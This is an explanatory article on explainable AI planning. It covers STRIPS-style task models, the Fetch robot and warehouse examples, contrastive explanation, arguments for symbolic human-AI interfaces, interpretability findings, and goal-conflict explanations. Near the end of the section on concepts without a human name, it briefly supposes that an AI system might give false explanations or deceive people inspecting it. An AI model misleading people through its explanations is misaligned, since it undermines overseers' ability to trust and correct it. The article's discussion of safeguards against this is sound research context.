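# Explainable AI planning with symbols as a common language between people and AI systems

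## What is an AI planner, and what counts as explaining its plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A planner takes a description of the current situation and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, lists energy grids, warehouses, air traffic control and search and rescue among the places where engineers now use planners. People there have to approve a plan, follow it or work next to the machine that carries it out, and when the plan looks odd they want to know why. Explainable planning is the study of how a planner can explain its plans to them.

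One proposal is that AI planners should explain their plans in symbols, meaning names people already use for facts and actions, such as "the arm is tucked" or "move". In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that explanation needs a vocabulary shared by the person and the system, even when the system computes internally with something quite different.

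### Describing a task

The classical way to write down a planning task goes back to STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970. Many planners today read a descendant of that notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A task in this style has five parts, M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩:

- F is a set of facts, each of which is either true or false. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set is false.
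- A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before it can run, add effects add(a), which it makes true, and delete effects del(a), which it makes false.
- I is the initial state.
- G is the goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end. Facts outside G can come out either way.
- C gives each action a cost greater than zero.

An action can run in a state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, in words, if all its preconditions are among the facts that hold. Running it produces the state

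s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which is the old state with the delete effects taken out and the add effects put in. Everything the action does not mention stays as it was.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action can run when its turn comes and the final state contains all of G. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

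### The Fetch robot

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that goes up and down. Fetch has to tuck its arm and lower its torso (crouch) before it drives, or it may topple over. At the start, the robot and a block are both at location 1, and the robot's hand is empty. The goal is a single fact, that the block is at location 2.

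| Action | Must hold before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up | robot at 1, block at 1, hand empty | holding block | block at 1, hand empty |
| tuck | (nothing) | hand tucked, crouched | (nothing) |
| crouch | (nothing) | crouched | (nothing) |
| move | robot at 1, hand tucked, crouched | robot at 2 | robot at 1 |
| put-down | robot at 2, holding block | block at 2, hand empty | holding block |

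Chakraborti and colleagues give definitions for tuck, crouch and move but none for pick-up and put-down, so the first and last rows are a plain reconstruction that fits their plan. Let every action cost 1. The plan they give is pick-up, tuck, move, put-down, and anyone can check it by hand:

| After | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| (start) | robot at 1, block at 1, hand empty |
| pick-up | robot at 1, holding block |
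| tuck | robot at 1, holding block, hand tucked, crouched |
| move | robot at 2, holding block, hand tucked, crouched |
| put-down | robot at 2, block at 2, hand empty, hand tucked, crouched |

The row above each action contains all of its preconditions. For example, move requires the robot to be at location 1 with its hand tucked and its torso down, and all three conditions hold after tuck. The last row also contains the goal, so the plan is valid.

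The plan is also optimal. Only pick-up and put-down change where the block is, the robot has to drive between them, and move requires a tucked hand, which only tuck provides. Any valid plan therefore needs all four actions and costs at least 4. The separate crouch action is unnecessary because tuck also lowers the torso. The order tuck, pick-up, move, put-down is also valid and costs the same, but only because the reconstructed pick-up leaves a tucked arm tucked. If pick-up unfolded the arm, as it would in a more careful model, only the original order would work in four steps.

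A plan is a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't include a step for when the block slips out of the gripper on the way. Put-down then cannot run, because the robot is no longer holding anything. A policy covers such cases. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy as a mapping from every state to the action to take there. This mapping can be very large. The Fetch task has only eight facts, which already allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations (most of them impossible in practice), and a task with a hundred facts allows about 10³⁰. A policy that large is too long to write out as a list, so in practice it takes the form of a compact rule, which may be a neural network.

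### The algorithm, the model and the plan

Someone who asks for an explanation of the Fetch plan could be asking about the search algorithm, the model of the task, or the plan itself. A 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues sorts the research along these lines.

An account of the search algorithm would describe how the planner found the plan. Many planners start from the initial state, work out which states the available actions lead to, and continue from whichever state they estimate is closest to the goal. In the Fetch task, three actions can run at the start (pick-up, tuck and crouch), so the account would begin with three branches and the estimate for each. This would help a developer find a bug, but *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues that it is the wrong answer for nearly everyone else. The explanation that the robot tucked its arm because this brought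 it closer to the goal is true but unhelpful. According to the paper, a person who asks why is looking for knowledge that they lack and believe the planner has.

In the Fetch case, the model contains that piece of knowledge, because it specifies that move requires a tucked hand. An explanation based on the model holds no matter which algorithm found the plan, because a plan's validity and cost depend on the model alone. Fox and colleagues add that models suit this purpose because the planning community has mostly followed Drew McDermott's maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice". Such a model describes what the actions do and leaves out hints on how to search, so a person can read it without knowing how planners work. Most research on explainable planning studies explanations based on the model.

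Explanations of the plan itself are most useful when the plan is long. A four-step plan needs no summary, but a plan with hundreds of steps is hard to take in even for someone who knows the model perfectly. The 2020 survey describes robots that narrate their routes at different levels of detail, and methods that group many actions under a few subgoals. For Fetch, a summary might be "collect the block and take it to location 2". This leaves out the tuck, which is the step a puzzled onlooker would ask about. For this reason, Fox and colleagues distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner chose it.

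The kind of explanation needed also depends on who is asking. In the survey's scheme, explanations of the algorithm are for algorithm designers, while explanations based on the model are for end users and often for the designers who wrote the model and want to find their mistakes in it.

### What people expect of an explanation

Planning researchers have borrowed their idea of a good explanation largely from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. They have adopted its view that explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

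Calling an explanation contrastive means that a person who asks why something happened is asking why it happened instead of something else, called the foil. In the question "Why did the robot tuck its arm instead of driving straight off?", the foil is the plan pick-up, move, put-down. This plan fails at its second step because move requires a tucked hand and a lowered torso, and the robot has neither. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for the full cause because one only has to find the difference between the two cases, a point that *Explainable AI* (2017) takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

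People often leave the foil out of their question. "Why did the robot tuck its arm?" might mean "instead of just crouching", and then the answer is that crouching lowers the torso but leaves the arm out. Or it might mean "after picking up the block instead of before", and then the answer, in the model above, is that there is no reason, since both orders cost the same. Both answers can count as explanations in the 2020 survey, where an explanation succeeds if the person can verify that the foil fails to solve the task or is no better than the plan.

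Selective means that people want one or two of the many causes. A complete answer to "What made the tuck necessary?" would include the goal, the block's position, both of the robot's posture requirements and the physics of toppling, but one fact is enough if it is the right one. If the answer is that move requires a lowered torso, the person can reply that the robot could have crouched. The requirement that the hand be tucked explains why the robot could neither drive off immediately nor just crouch first. Sreedharan and colleagues turn selectivity into a formal requirement that an explanation contain the least information that does the job. This reading of Miller is more convenient than faithful. In the research he reviews, cognitive biases influence which causes people pick, so they may not pick the smallest set. The 2020 survey itself cites a study in which people valued some explanations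 over others that were equal by the formal measure.

Explanations are social in that the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. A technician who knows that the torso has to be down might ask, "Why is there no crouch step in the plan?" The right reply is that tuck also lowers the torso. That reply would mean very little to a visitor who has never thought about the torso. So the planner needs to estimate the listener's beliefs about the robot, and those beliefs may differ from the planner's own model.

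Miller's fourth finding is that explanations that cite causes work better than ones that cite probabilities. This makes no difference for Fetch, whose actions always work, but it would for a policy whose actions sometimes fail.

Nearly all of this evidence is about people explaining things to people. Miller argues that it also applies to machines, partly because of an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people ascribe human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same sort of explanation from them. This prediction is plausible, but only experiments with real planners and users can show whether it is true.

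### Readable models and learned policies

Every answer about Fetch so far came from reading the table of actions, which a person can also use to test an answer. If they delete "hand tucked" from the preconditions of move and plan again, tuck is no longer necessary, because crouch now works just as well. If they also delete "crouched", three steps are enough. So the explanation named a condition that the decision depends on.

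Suppose engineers had instead trained a neural network by trial and error to turn camera images and joint angles into motor commands. It might tuck the arm just as reliably, because the robot fell in training whenever its arm was outstretched. But no table would have a row containing "hand tucked", and there would be no line to delete. To explain the network's behavior, people would have to test it and describe the results in their own words, which requires a separate set of methods.

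The two cases are not always clearly separate. Fox and colleagues give AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as an example of a system whose individual moves nobody can fully account for. AlphaGo searched with a readable model, the rules of Go, but people could not read how its learned networks judged positions. A readable model doesn't make explanation easy either. Fox and colleagues point to linear programming, a standard and well-understood optimisation method whose results are still hard to justify without appealing to authority. And when a task has no solution, the proof can be so large that only a specialist could use it.

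### From expert systems to explainable planning

Programs could explain their decisions long before there was a literature on explainable planning. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, answered "Why" and "How" questions, as *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) recounts. An interface called TEIRESIAS did this by showing the rules that MYCIN had applied. In an example from *Knowledge Technologies* (2008), it explains that an organism is staphylococcus because of its stain, its shape and its growth in clumps. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), physicians ranked explaining decisions first among fifteen desirable abilities of such a system, and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. MYCIN still failed to reach the wards, partly because a consultation took twenty minutes and the clinics had no terminals.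 Its explanations were also limited to the rules themselves. One rule linked living in the San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection, but nothing in the program recorded why. In 1988 Johanna Moore and William Swartout criticized this approach as the myth of "recap as explanation". By then a few newer systems already stored more of the missing knowledge. NEOMYCIN held an explicit strategy for diagnosis, and the Explainable Expert System, a framework for building such programs, held the higher-level knowledge that a program's rules came from. Research slowed after the 1980s and picked up again when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme on explainable AI that dealt mainly with machine learning. Fox and colleagues responded in 2017 with a call for explainable planning, arguing that planners already work from models people can read. They set out six questions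 a planner should be able to answer, starting with "Why did you do that?" and ending with why there is no need to replan when the world has not behaved as expected.

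## Why should people and AI systems communicate in symbols?

Many systems that choose actions today are neural networks that learned their own representations, so they lack the readable models that Fox and colleagues had in mind. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that such systems should communicate in symbols anyway. They wrote the paper for the "blue sky" track of the AI conference AAAI. It contains an argument and a research programme, illustrated with the group's earlier systems, but no new experiment.

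The argument has four premises:

1. Whether an AI system reasons in symbols internally and whether it communicates in symbols are separate questions.
2. People and AI systems should interact in the way that suits the people.
3. Without shared symbols, either people have to learn the system's internal representations, or both sides have to exchange raw data such as video.
4. Raw data takes people too much mental effort when they could have put the knowledge into words.

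AI systems should therefore be able to explain themselves and take advice in symbols that already mean something to the people they work with.

### Symbols inside the machine and symbols at the interface

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, its researchers often pursue two unrelated aims. Some expect machines to reason better if they form abstractions and compute with them, while others want a language that people and machines can share. The paper argues only for the shared language and leaves open whether machines need symbols to reason.

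A system can achieve either of the two aims without the other. A network that drives the Fetch robot might develop an internal variable for how far the robot's weight has shifted to one side. That abstraction would be useful for the network, but it wouldn't match "hand tucked" or any other phrase an onlooker would use. Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect a system's own abstractions to match human ones. Conversely, a network without anything like symbols inside it could still explain its behavior if engineers built a translator around it.

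AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, shows that a system can reason in symbols without being able to explain its decisions. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and users can give it new lemmas (intermediate results) to work with. But it cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, because a neural network makes that choice. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) finds the same asymmetry across DeepMind's Alpha systems, which take symbolic input well but explain their decisions poorly. The paper rates AI systems on reasoning and on interfacing separately, where interfacing means that users can guide the system and the system can explain itself to them.

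In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) predicts that symbols will matter less inside machines and more in their interactions with people. Sun's example is a road junction that only autonomous cars use. The cars exchange data and predict each other's paths, so they may not need a traffic light. But a pedestrian at the crossing cannot inspect hundreds of interacting AI systems, and a city cannot legislate over neural representations, so the light stays for people's sake. Kambhampati and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on Sun's forecast about the insides of machines, and works just as well if machines turn out to reason in symbols of their own.

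Keeping the two kinds of symbol apart carries a risk, because a word can then mean one thing to the person and something else in the network. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require stopping, the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. The system would then stop correctly for a pedestrian but explain that the light was red. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people. Marra and colleagues conclude that an explanation like "the light was red" is faithful only to the symbolic part of the system, since it leaves out how the network arrived at its symbols.

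### The proposed architecture

In the design that Kambhampati and colleagues sketch, the decision-making component works entirely from its own internal model, which may be unreadable. Outside this component is a set of concepts, each with a grounding that connects the word to the system's raw data and internal states. One module uses the concepts to generate explanations, and another uses them to interpret advice.

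Suppose an opaque network controls Fetch and someone asks why the robot tucked its arm instead of driving straight off. An explanation could come about like this:

1. The system runs the foil in a simulator from many starting states.
2. For each state, a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples) reports whether "hand tucked" holds, and others do the same for the remaining concepts.
3. The explanation module finds that driving fails whenever the hand is not tucked.
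4. It adds "move requires hand tucked" to a symbolic model and gives this as its answer.

The module builds this symbolic model piece by piece for the conversation, and the network never uses it, so the model is an approximation of what the network does. The group had already built a similar prototype, which also attaches a degree of uncertainty to each piece.

Advice goes the other way, from people to the AI system. A person might tell Fetch to keep its arm in when people are near. The advice module has to ground "people are near" in the camera images and then turn the sentence into a constraint on what the network may do. In 1959, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called Advice Taker that would take this sort of advice.

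The shared concepts also give the system a way to represent what the person believes about it. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) treat an explanation as a change to the person's model of the agent, and the person's advice as a change to the agent's own model. Both depend on a vocabulary that covers the topic. Kambhampati and colleagues list three tasks among the main open problems: collecting this vocabulary, grounding it and noticing its gaps.

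### Could people read the internals instead?

In half a sentence, Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss the idea that people should learn the machine's representations, calling it "a rather poor way for us to design our future". This is mostly a judgement about who should adapt. Sun supports it with the practical point that human memory and attention have hardly changed while machines have grown far more complex. But the judgement would matter less if the machines' internals turned out to be easy to read, and researchers have made real progress on reading them since 2021.

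In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that the individual neurons of large networks are mostly understandable. One of his examples is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as proof that networks pack unrelated ideas together at random, but Cammarata points out that both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*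 that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting a network's activity into more readable parts.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that labels for neurons can fully explain a network, because a neuron for pointed objects could do something different when it fires together with another one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make a similar point with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped its entire nervous system, but the map was not enough to understand the worm.

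Even when researchers succeed in interpreting a network's internals, they usually express what they find in words. Cammarata, for example, understood his neuron once he had the word "pointed" for it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model translates a snapshot of the network's activity into text, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone, and training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. So this research supplies material for a symbolic interface more than it replaces one.

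It could be a better interface than the 2021 design's, though, because researchers can test whether a word they find inside the network takes part in the decision. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies patterns inside the company's model Claude that each correspond to a word. When Claude was given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the computation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. An explanation that mentions the spider would therefore describe a step the answer depends on. A symbolic model that engineers fit from outside can match a network's behavior without any assurance that its symbols take part in the network's decisions.

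The translations can still be wrong. Anthropic found that its text explanations sometimes contain details missing from the transcript. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a pattern in a small network that researchers labelled "God". A feature like that might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even to text with no logical connection to the label.

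### Raw data and knowledge people can put into words

Kambhampati and colleagues count images, video and recorded movements as raw data, and coin the term "space time signal tubes" for them. They also include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. They claim that people cannot cope with the mental load of communicating only through such data, and suggest that this is perhaps why humans evolved a symbolic language. They do not measure this load, but the group has since compared saliency maps with symbolic explanations in a user experiment.

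Stating a rule in words can take much less effort than teaching it by example. Suppose Fetch's owner wants it to drive only when certain conditions hold, and those conditions are some selection from ten yes-or-no facts. The owner could state the rule in one sentence. Without words, the owner could teach it by watching pairs of video clips and picking the better one each time, which is how developers train many AI systems on human preferences. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections, and each choice rules out at most about half of those remaining, so the owner would need at least ten pairs. In practice it would take more, because clips rarely split the possibilities evenly. This rough calculation assumes that the system already tracks the ten facts. If it has only pixels to go on, far more rules would fit the owner's choices.

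This works because the owner can state the rule. Much human knowledge can't be stated this way. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face but cannot write down how they do it. Explicit knowledge is what they can write down, such as the rules of Rubik's Cube. In a 2021 essay for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati argues that AI research succeeded with tacit tasks by learning from examples, then used the same method on tasks that didn't need it. One research team trained a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples instead of giving it the simple rules. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and insists on learning them by watching colleagues.

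Kambhampati also considers the reply that learning systems will develop shared words on their own, since human brains are networks of neurons too and did so. He answered "Perhaps", but noted that AI was far from that point. His answer is now partly out of date, because language models take instructions in ordinary sentences. It is still an open question whether the sentences they produce match what goes on inside them.

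Pictures and demonstrations are often better than symbols for conveying tacit knowledge. Someone who wants Fetch to pick up a ripe peach without bruising it will do better to guide the gripper by hand than to describe the pressure. Something similar happens inside language models. Anthropic's researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An explanation built from those patterns would account for how Claude named the language but not for how it wrote in it.

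Pictures can also help with explicit knowledge. Kambhampati's essay mentions that surgical skin markings next to harmless moles could mislead a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. If the markings caused the decision, an image highlighting them might have shown a dermatologist this at a glance. An explanation in concepts would have shown it only if someone had included "ink mark" in the list of concepts.

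Kambhampati and colleagues leave room for such cases. They ask for a symbolic interface in addition to images, videos and demonstrations, and they suggest that a system could use saliency maps to help a person find a missing concept. One of their own systems combines symbols with images. A person names the relevant objects, and software converts the names into image regions for the network to learn from. In their abstract in the conference proceedings, they go further and demand that AI systems at least handle their input and output in symbolic terms. Their arguments about tacit knowledge support only the weaker request for symbols alongside other forms of communication.

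### What a symbol leaves out

Sun supports symbolic interfaces but also states the most general objection to them. A symbol represents many situations in the same way, and reasoning cannot then recover the differences between them. For example, a red light looks the same whether the road is empty or a lorry is coming.

For a planner, the objection takes a simple mathematical form. Let g(s) be the set of concepts that hold in state s, and let π(s) be the action the policy chooses there. Suppose there are two states s₁ and s₂ with

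g(s₁) = g(s₂) but π(s₁) ≠ π(s₂)

If a set of concepts can't distinguish two states in which an AI system acts differently, an explanation that uses only those concepts can't account for the difference. Suppose a learned policy drives the Fetch robot at full speed with a light block and slowly with a heavy one. If the vocabulary has "holding block" but no word for the block's weight, the same explanation has to cover both speeds, and it can be right about at most one of them.

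Keeping the symbols outside the system's internal reasoning removes part of the problem of an incomplete vocabulary. A classical planner reasons over the symbols, so a missing fact damages its plan. In the architecture of Kambhampati and colleagues, the network still has access to the weight of the block, so Fetch drives safely even if the vocabulary has no symbol for weight, and only the explanation is incomplete. Miller found that people expect explanations to be selective, so leaving out details is not always a fault. It is a fault when the missing detail determined the decision, and a person cannot tell from the explanation alone whether this has happened.

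Adding the concept "heavy" would fix the example, but no finite list of concepts fixes every case, because a camera image can vary in far more ways than a person has words for. Anthropic found that word-linked patterns make up less than a tenth of a language model's internal activity and hold only a few dozen concepts at a time. But when the researchers suppressed these patterns, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while the model remained fluent. If planners built on such networks work similarly, words would capture a small part of their activity but an important part of their planning.

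### Concepts without a human name

Compression matters more because people cannot always add the missing word. Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that often the word does not exist. They picture two overlapping sets, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts machines have. Existing vocabulary works at best in the overlap. The pattern that led AlphaGo to its 37th move in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 lies outside it. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues write that the general concept behind it is still not understood.

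They expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. They also distrust familiar labels for machine concepts. If researchers find a neuron that tracks the mood of a text and call it the "sentiment neuron", they will tend to assume it represents what people mean by sentiment. The pedestrian that counted as a red light shows where this can lead.

They propose coining new words. In one experiment they added a word for response length to a language model and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word. They could then control the length of the model's answers by using the word in ordinary prompts. People can also learn concepts from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, extracted chess concepts that human players lacked, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world title.

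Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words can describe any concept, even if the description takes a paragraph, but they consider this impractical. People who had no word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, suggesting that a superhuman system could use methods from tutoring software to teach people its concepts. That shifts some of the work onto people, which conflicts somewhat with the premise that interaction should suit them, although grandmasters who learn a new idea clearly benefit.

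Both groups want to use words, but they disagree about how often the existing words are not enough. For many planners they should usually be enough, because people designed places like warehouses and airports and have already named the docks, shelves and runways. Explanation is harder when a learned policy chooses one route over another because of a regularity nobody has noticed.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the language model itself teach people, by working out in conversation what a person already understands and building on it. They concede that this method can miss important behavior in a model that tries to deceive, and they recommend inspecting the model's internals for high-stakes safety work. The same caution applies to a planner's symbolic explanations, because a shared vocabulary also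 makes false explanations easier to understand if the system has a reason to mislead the person.

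## How does a planner answer "why this plan and not that one"?

A person may know every action, precondition and cost in the symbolic model they share with a planner and still not see why the plan is a good one, because the planner has compared far more combinations of actions than anyone could work through by hand. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term inference reconciliation for explanations that make up for this difference in computing power.

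### Trying out the alternative

The most direct way to answer is to try the alternative the person has in mind. Software turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the task, runs the planner again and shows the two plans side by side. Fox and colleagues sketched this method in 2017, and Krarup, Krivic and colleagues worked it out in detail in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021). For a model Π and a constraint φ, they define a restricted model Π × φ such that every plan for Π × φ is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. They call a plan for the restricted model a hypothetical plan.

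The planner itself doesn't have to change, because extra facts in the model can express the constraint. In the notation of the Fetch example, the software can forbid an action a like this:

I′ = I ∪ {not-done-a}, G′ = G ∪ {not-done-a}, del′(a) = del(a) ∪ {not-done-a}

The new fact holds at the start and must hold at the end, and a deletes it. No action adds it back, so no plan that contains a can reach the goal. To force a into the plan, the software adds a fact that only a makes true:

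G′ = G ∪ {done-a}, add′(a) = add(a) ∪ {done-a}

Similar additions can change the order of two actions or confine an action to a time window.

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the method with a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. Only one robot fits at a shelf at a time. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can unload there, and it can't do so while carrying a pallet. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Plans are measured by their duration in minutes, and shorter is better. In the planner's solution, Tom prepares shelves 6 and 1 and then drives on to shelf 2, while Jerry delivers both pallets.

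Someone might ask why Tom drives to shelf 2, since it has nothing left to do. The software forbids that drive and plans again:

| | Original plan | Plan without the drive to shelf 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet 1 | Jerry delivers it by 12.5 | Jerry delivers it by 23.5 |
| Pallet 2 | Jerry delivers it by 20.0 | Tom delivers it by 20.5 |
| Cost | 20.003 | 23.502 |

Tom drives to shelf 2 so that Jerry can deliver pallet 2 to shelf 1. If Tom can't make that drive, it blocks shelf 1. In the new plan, Tom goes back to shelf 6 and fetches pallet 2 itself, while Jerry waits at shelf 5 for eleven minutes with pallet 1. The seemingly pointless drive saves about three and a half minutes.

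A person can also ask why the plan doesn't use a different action at a particular moment. For example, Tom prepares shelf 6 early in the plan, although pallet 2 is right there, and someone might ask why it doesn't load the pallet instead. The software follows the original plan up to that moment, carries out the person's action and plans from the resulting state. In this case no plan can finish the task, because both robots are carrying pallets and neither can prepare a shelf, so neither can ever unload.

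Fox and colleagues noticed that after such a swap, the planner may undo the person's action and continue as before. Forbidding the planner to return to the earlier state doesn't solve the problem, because it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later. The comparison then shows only how much worse the plan is with the detour, which may be all the person wanted to know.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three domains and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% fitted one of seven contrastive types. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan rather than left out. The next, with 35, was why the planner chose one action over another in a given state. The participants knew the models well, so the result applies when people and the planner share a model, and may not hold for newcomers. The researchers also sorted the questions themselves.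 For the most common type, the foil is only the absence of the action.

Sarwar applies the method to hybrid systems, whose models mix discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a car's speed. Two of the eight question types in this work are about whether a plan could take less time or fewer steps. For these, Sarwar's tool repeatedly changes the model and replans, using bisection to narrow the limit on time or steps, to find the best competing plan the planner can produce.

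### What a second plan leaves unexplained

A constraint can remove plans from the set of valid ones but cannot add any. If c* is the cost of the best plan, then

c*(Π × φ) ≥ c*(Π)

If a planner always finds the best plan, the comparison therefore settles which plan is better. Most planners for large tasks stop at a good plan, so the hypothetical plan can have a lower cost than the original. Krarup and colleagues tested this with randomly generated questions on standard benchmark problems. In one case, replacing a single action cut a plan's cost from about 256 to about 171. A question can thus reveal a weak plan. But a higher cost for the hypothetical plan doesn't prove that the person's idea was worse, since the planner may not have found the best plan that uses it.

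Sometimes the planner finds no alternative plan to compare. It failed to solve 86 of the 840 constrained problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of them. Forbidding an action caused the most failures, 30 in 120 attempts. Otherwise the constraint added little time, and the median delay was under four seconds for every problem.

The planner can also return a plan that technically answers a question without addressing what the user wanted to know. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan had him prepare it, but nobody then used the shelf. They added a stricter constraint that the action had to contribute to a goal. In the next plan, Tom put pallet 1 on shelf 4, picked it up again and carried it to shelf 6. This plan took 29 minutes, and the stop at shelf 4 still served no purpose.

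An example from Fox and colleagues shows a more serious gap, in which the alternative plans don't contain the reason for the original choice. Two Mars rovers collect data in a plan that lasts 53 time units, and someone asks why Rover 0 takes the rock sample. Without that action, the plan takes 63 units and Rover 1 does all the work. The person might then ask why Rover 1 does everything. If the software now requires Rover 0 to do something, the planner returns the same plan with one useless drive added. Rover 0 takes the rock sample because that is the only job it can do. It can't reach the site of the soil sample, and only Rover 1 has a camera suitable for the picture. The person has to infer this from the new plans or, as Fox and colleagues did, look into the task itself.

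Krarup and colleagues had 20 volunteers explore the warehouse plan by asking questions. Half saw the new plan with its differences from the original highlighted, and half saw it without highlighting. The median rating of the explanations was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Several people who saw the highlighting still wanted the logic behind a decision, or an argument for choosing one thing over another. The study measured satisfaction rather than understanding and had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone understand the plan better.

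### Conflicts between goals

In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) propose answering with what all plans that follow the person's suggestion have in common, because two plans can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. In their example, a truck has 13 units of fuel, enough to deliver any two of three packages but not all three. If the plan leaves out the first package and someone asks why, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up one of the other two. This is true of every possible plan with 13 units of fuel, but would no longer hold with 16.

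Researchers call this setting oversubscription planning, because there are more goals than any one plan can achieve. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions to describe the conflicts. Let G be the set of goals the person wants to achieve, and call a set of goals solvable if some plan achieves all of them.

- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set U ⊆ G that is unsolvable, although every proper subset of U is solvable. It is a conflict with nothing superfluous in it.
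- A minimal correction set is a set R ⊆ G whose removal makes the remaining goals G \ R solvable, although removing only part of R is not enough. It is a smallest repair, in the sense that the person can't keep any of the goals in it without giving up others.

In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match clash because both have to happen in the evening, though each is possible by itself. The only minimal unsolvable subset is therefore {cooking, match}. All three goals together are also unsolvable, but that set isn't minimal, because the clash remains without the shopping. Dropping either cooking or the match resolves the clash and dropping the shopping doesn't, so the minimal correction sets are {cooking} and {match}.

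The minimal conflicts and the minimal correction sets determine each other. A correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict, and the minimal correction sets are exactly those that do so without removing any goal unnecessarily. If the shop is open only during the match, there are two conflicts, {cooking, match} and {shopping, match}. The parent can resolve both conflicts by dropping either the match or cooking and shopping together.

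This second version shows why a person may need both kinds of answer. Say the current plan includes shopping and cooking, and the parent asks, "Why can't we go to the match?" One correct reason is the conflict between the match and cooking. But if the parent then cancels dinner, the match is still impossible because of the shopping. The question "How can we go to the match?" calls for a correction, which lists everything the parent must drop to keep the match. Here, that is both shopping and cooking.

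Neither tells the parent what to choose. In the original example, suppose the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1. The best afternoon is then the match and the shopping. The planner doesn't have these values and can find the conflict without them. This is useful when people can't state their preferences in advance and discover them by looking at trade-offs.

### Too many conflicts

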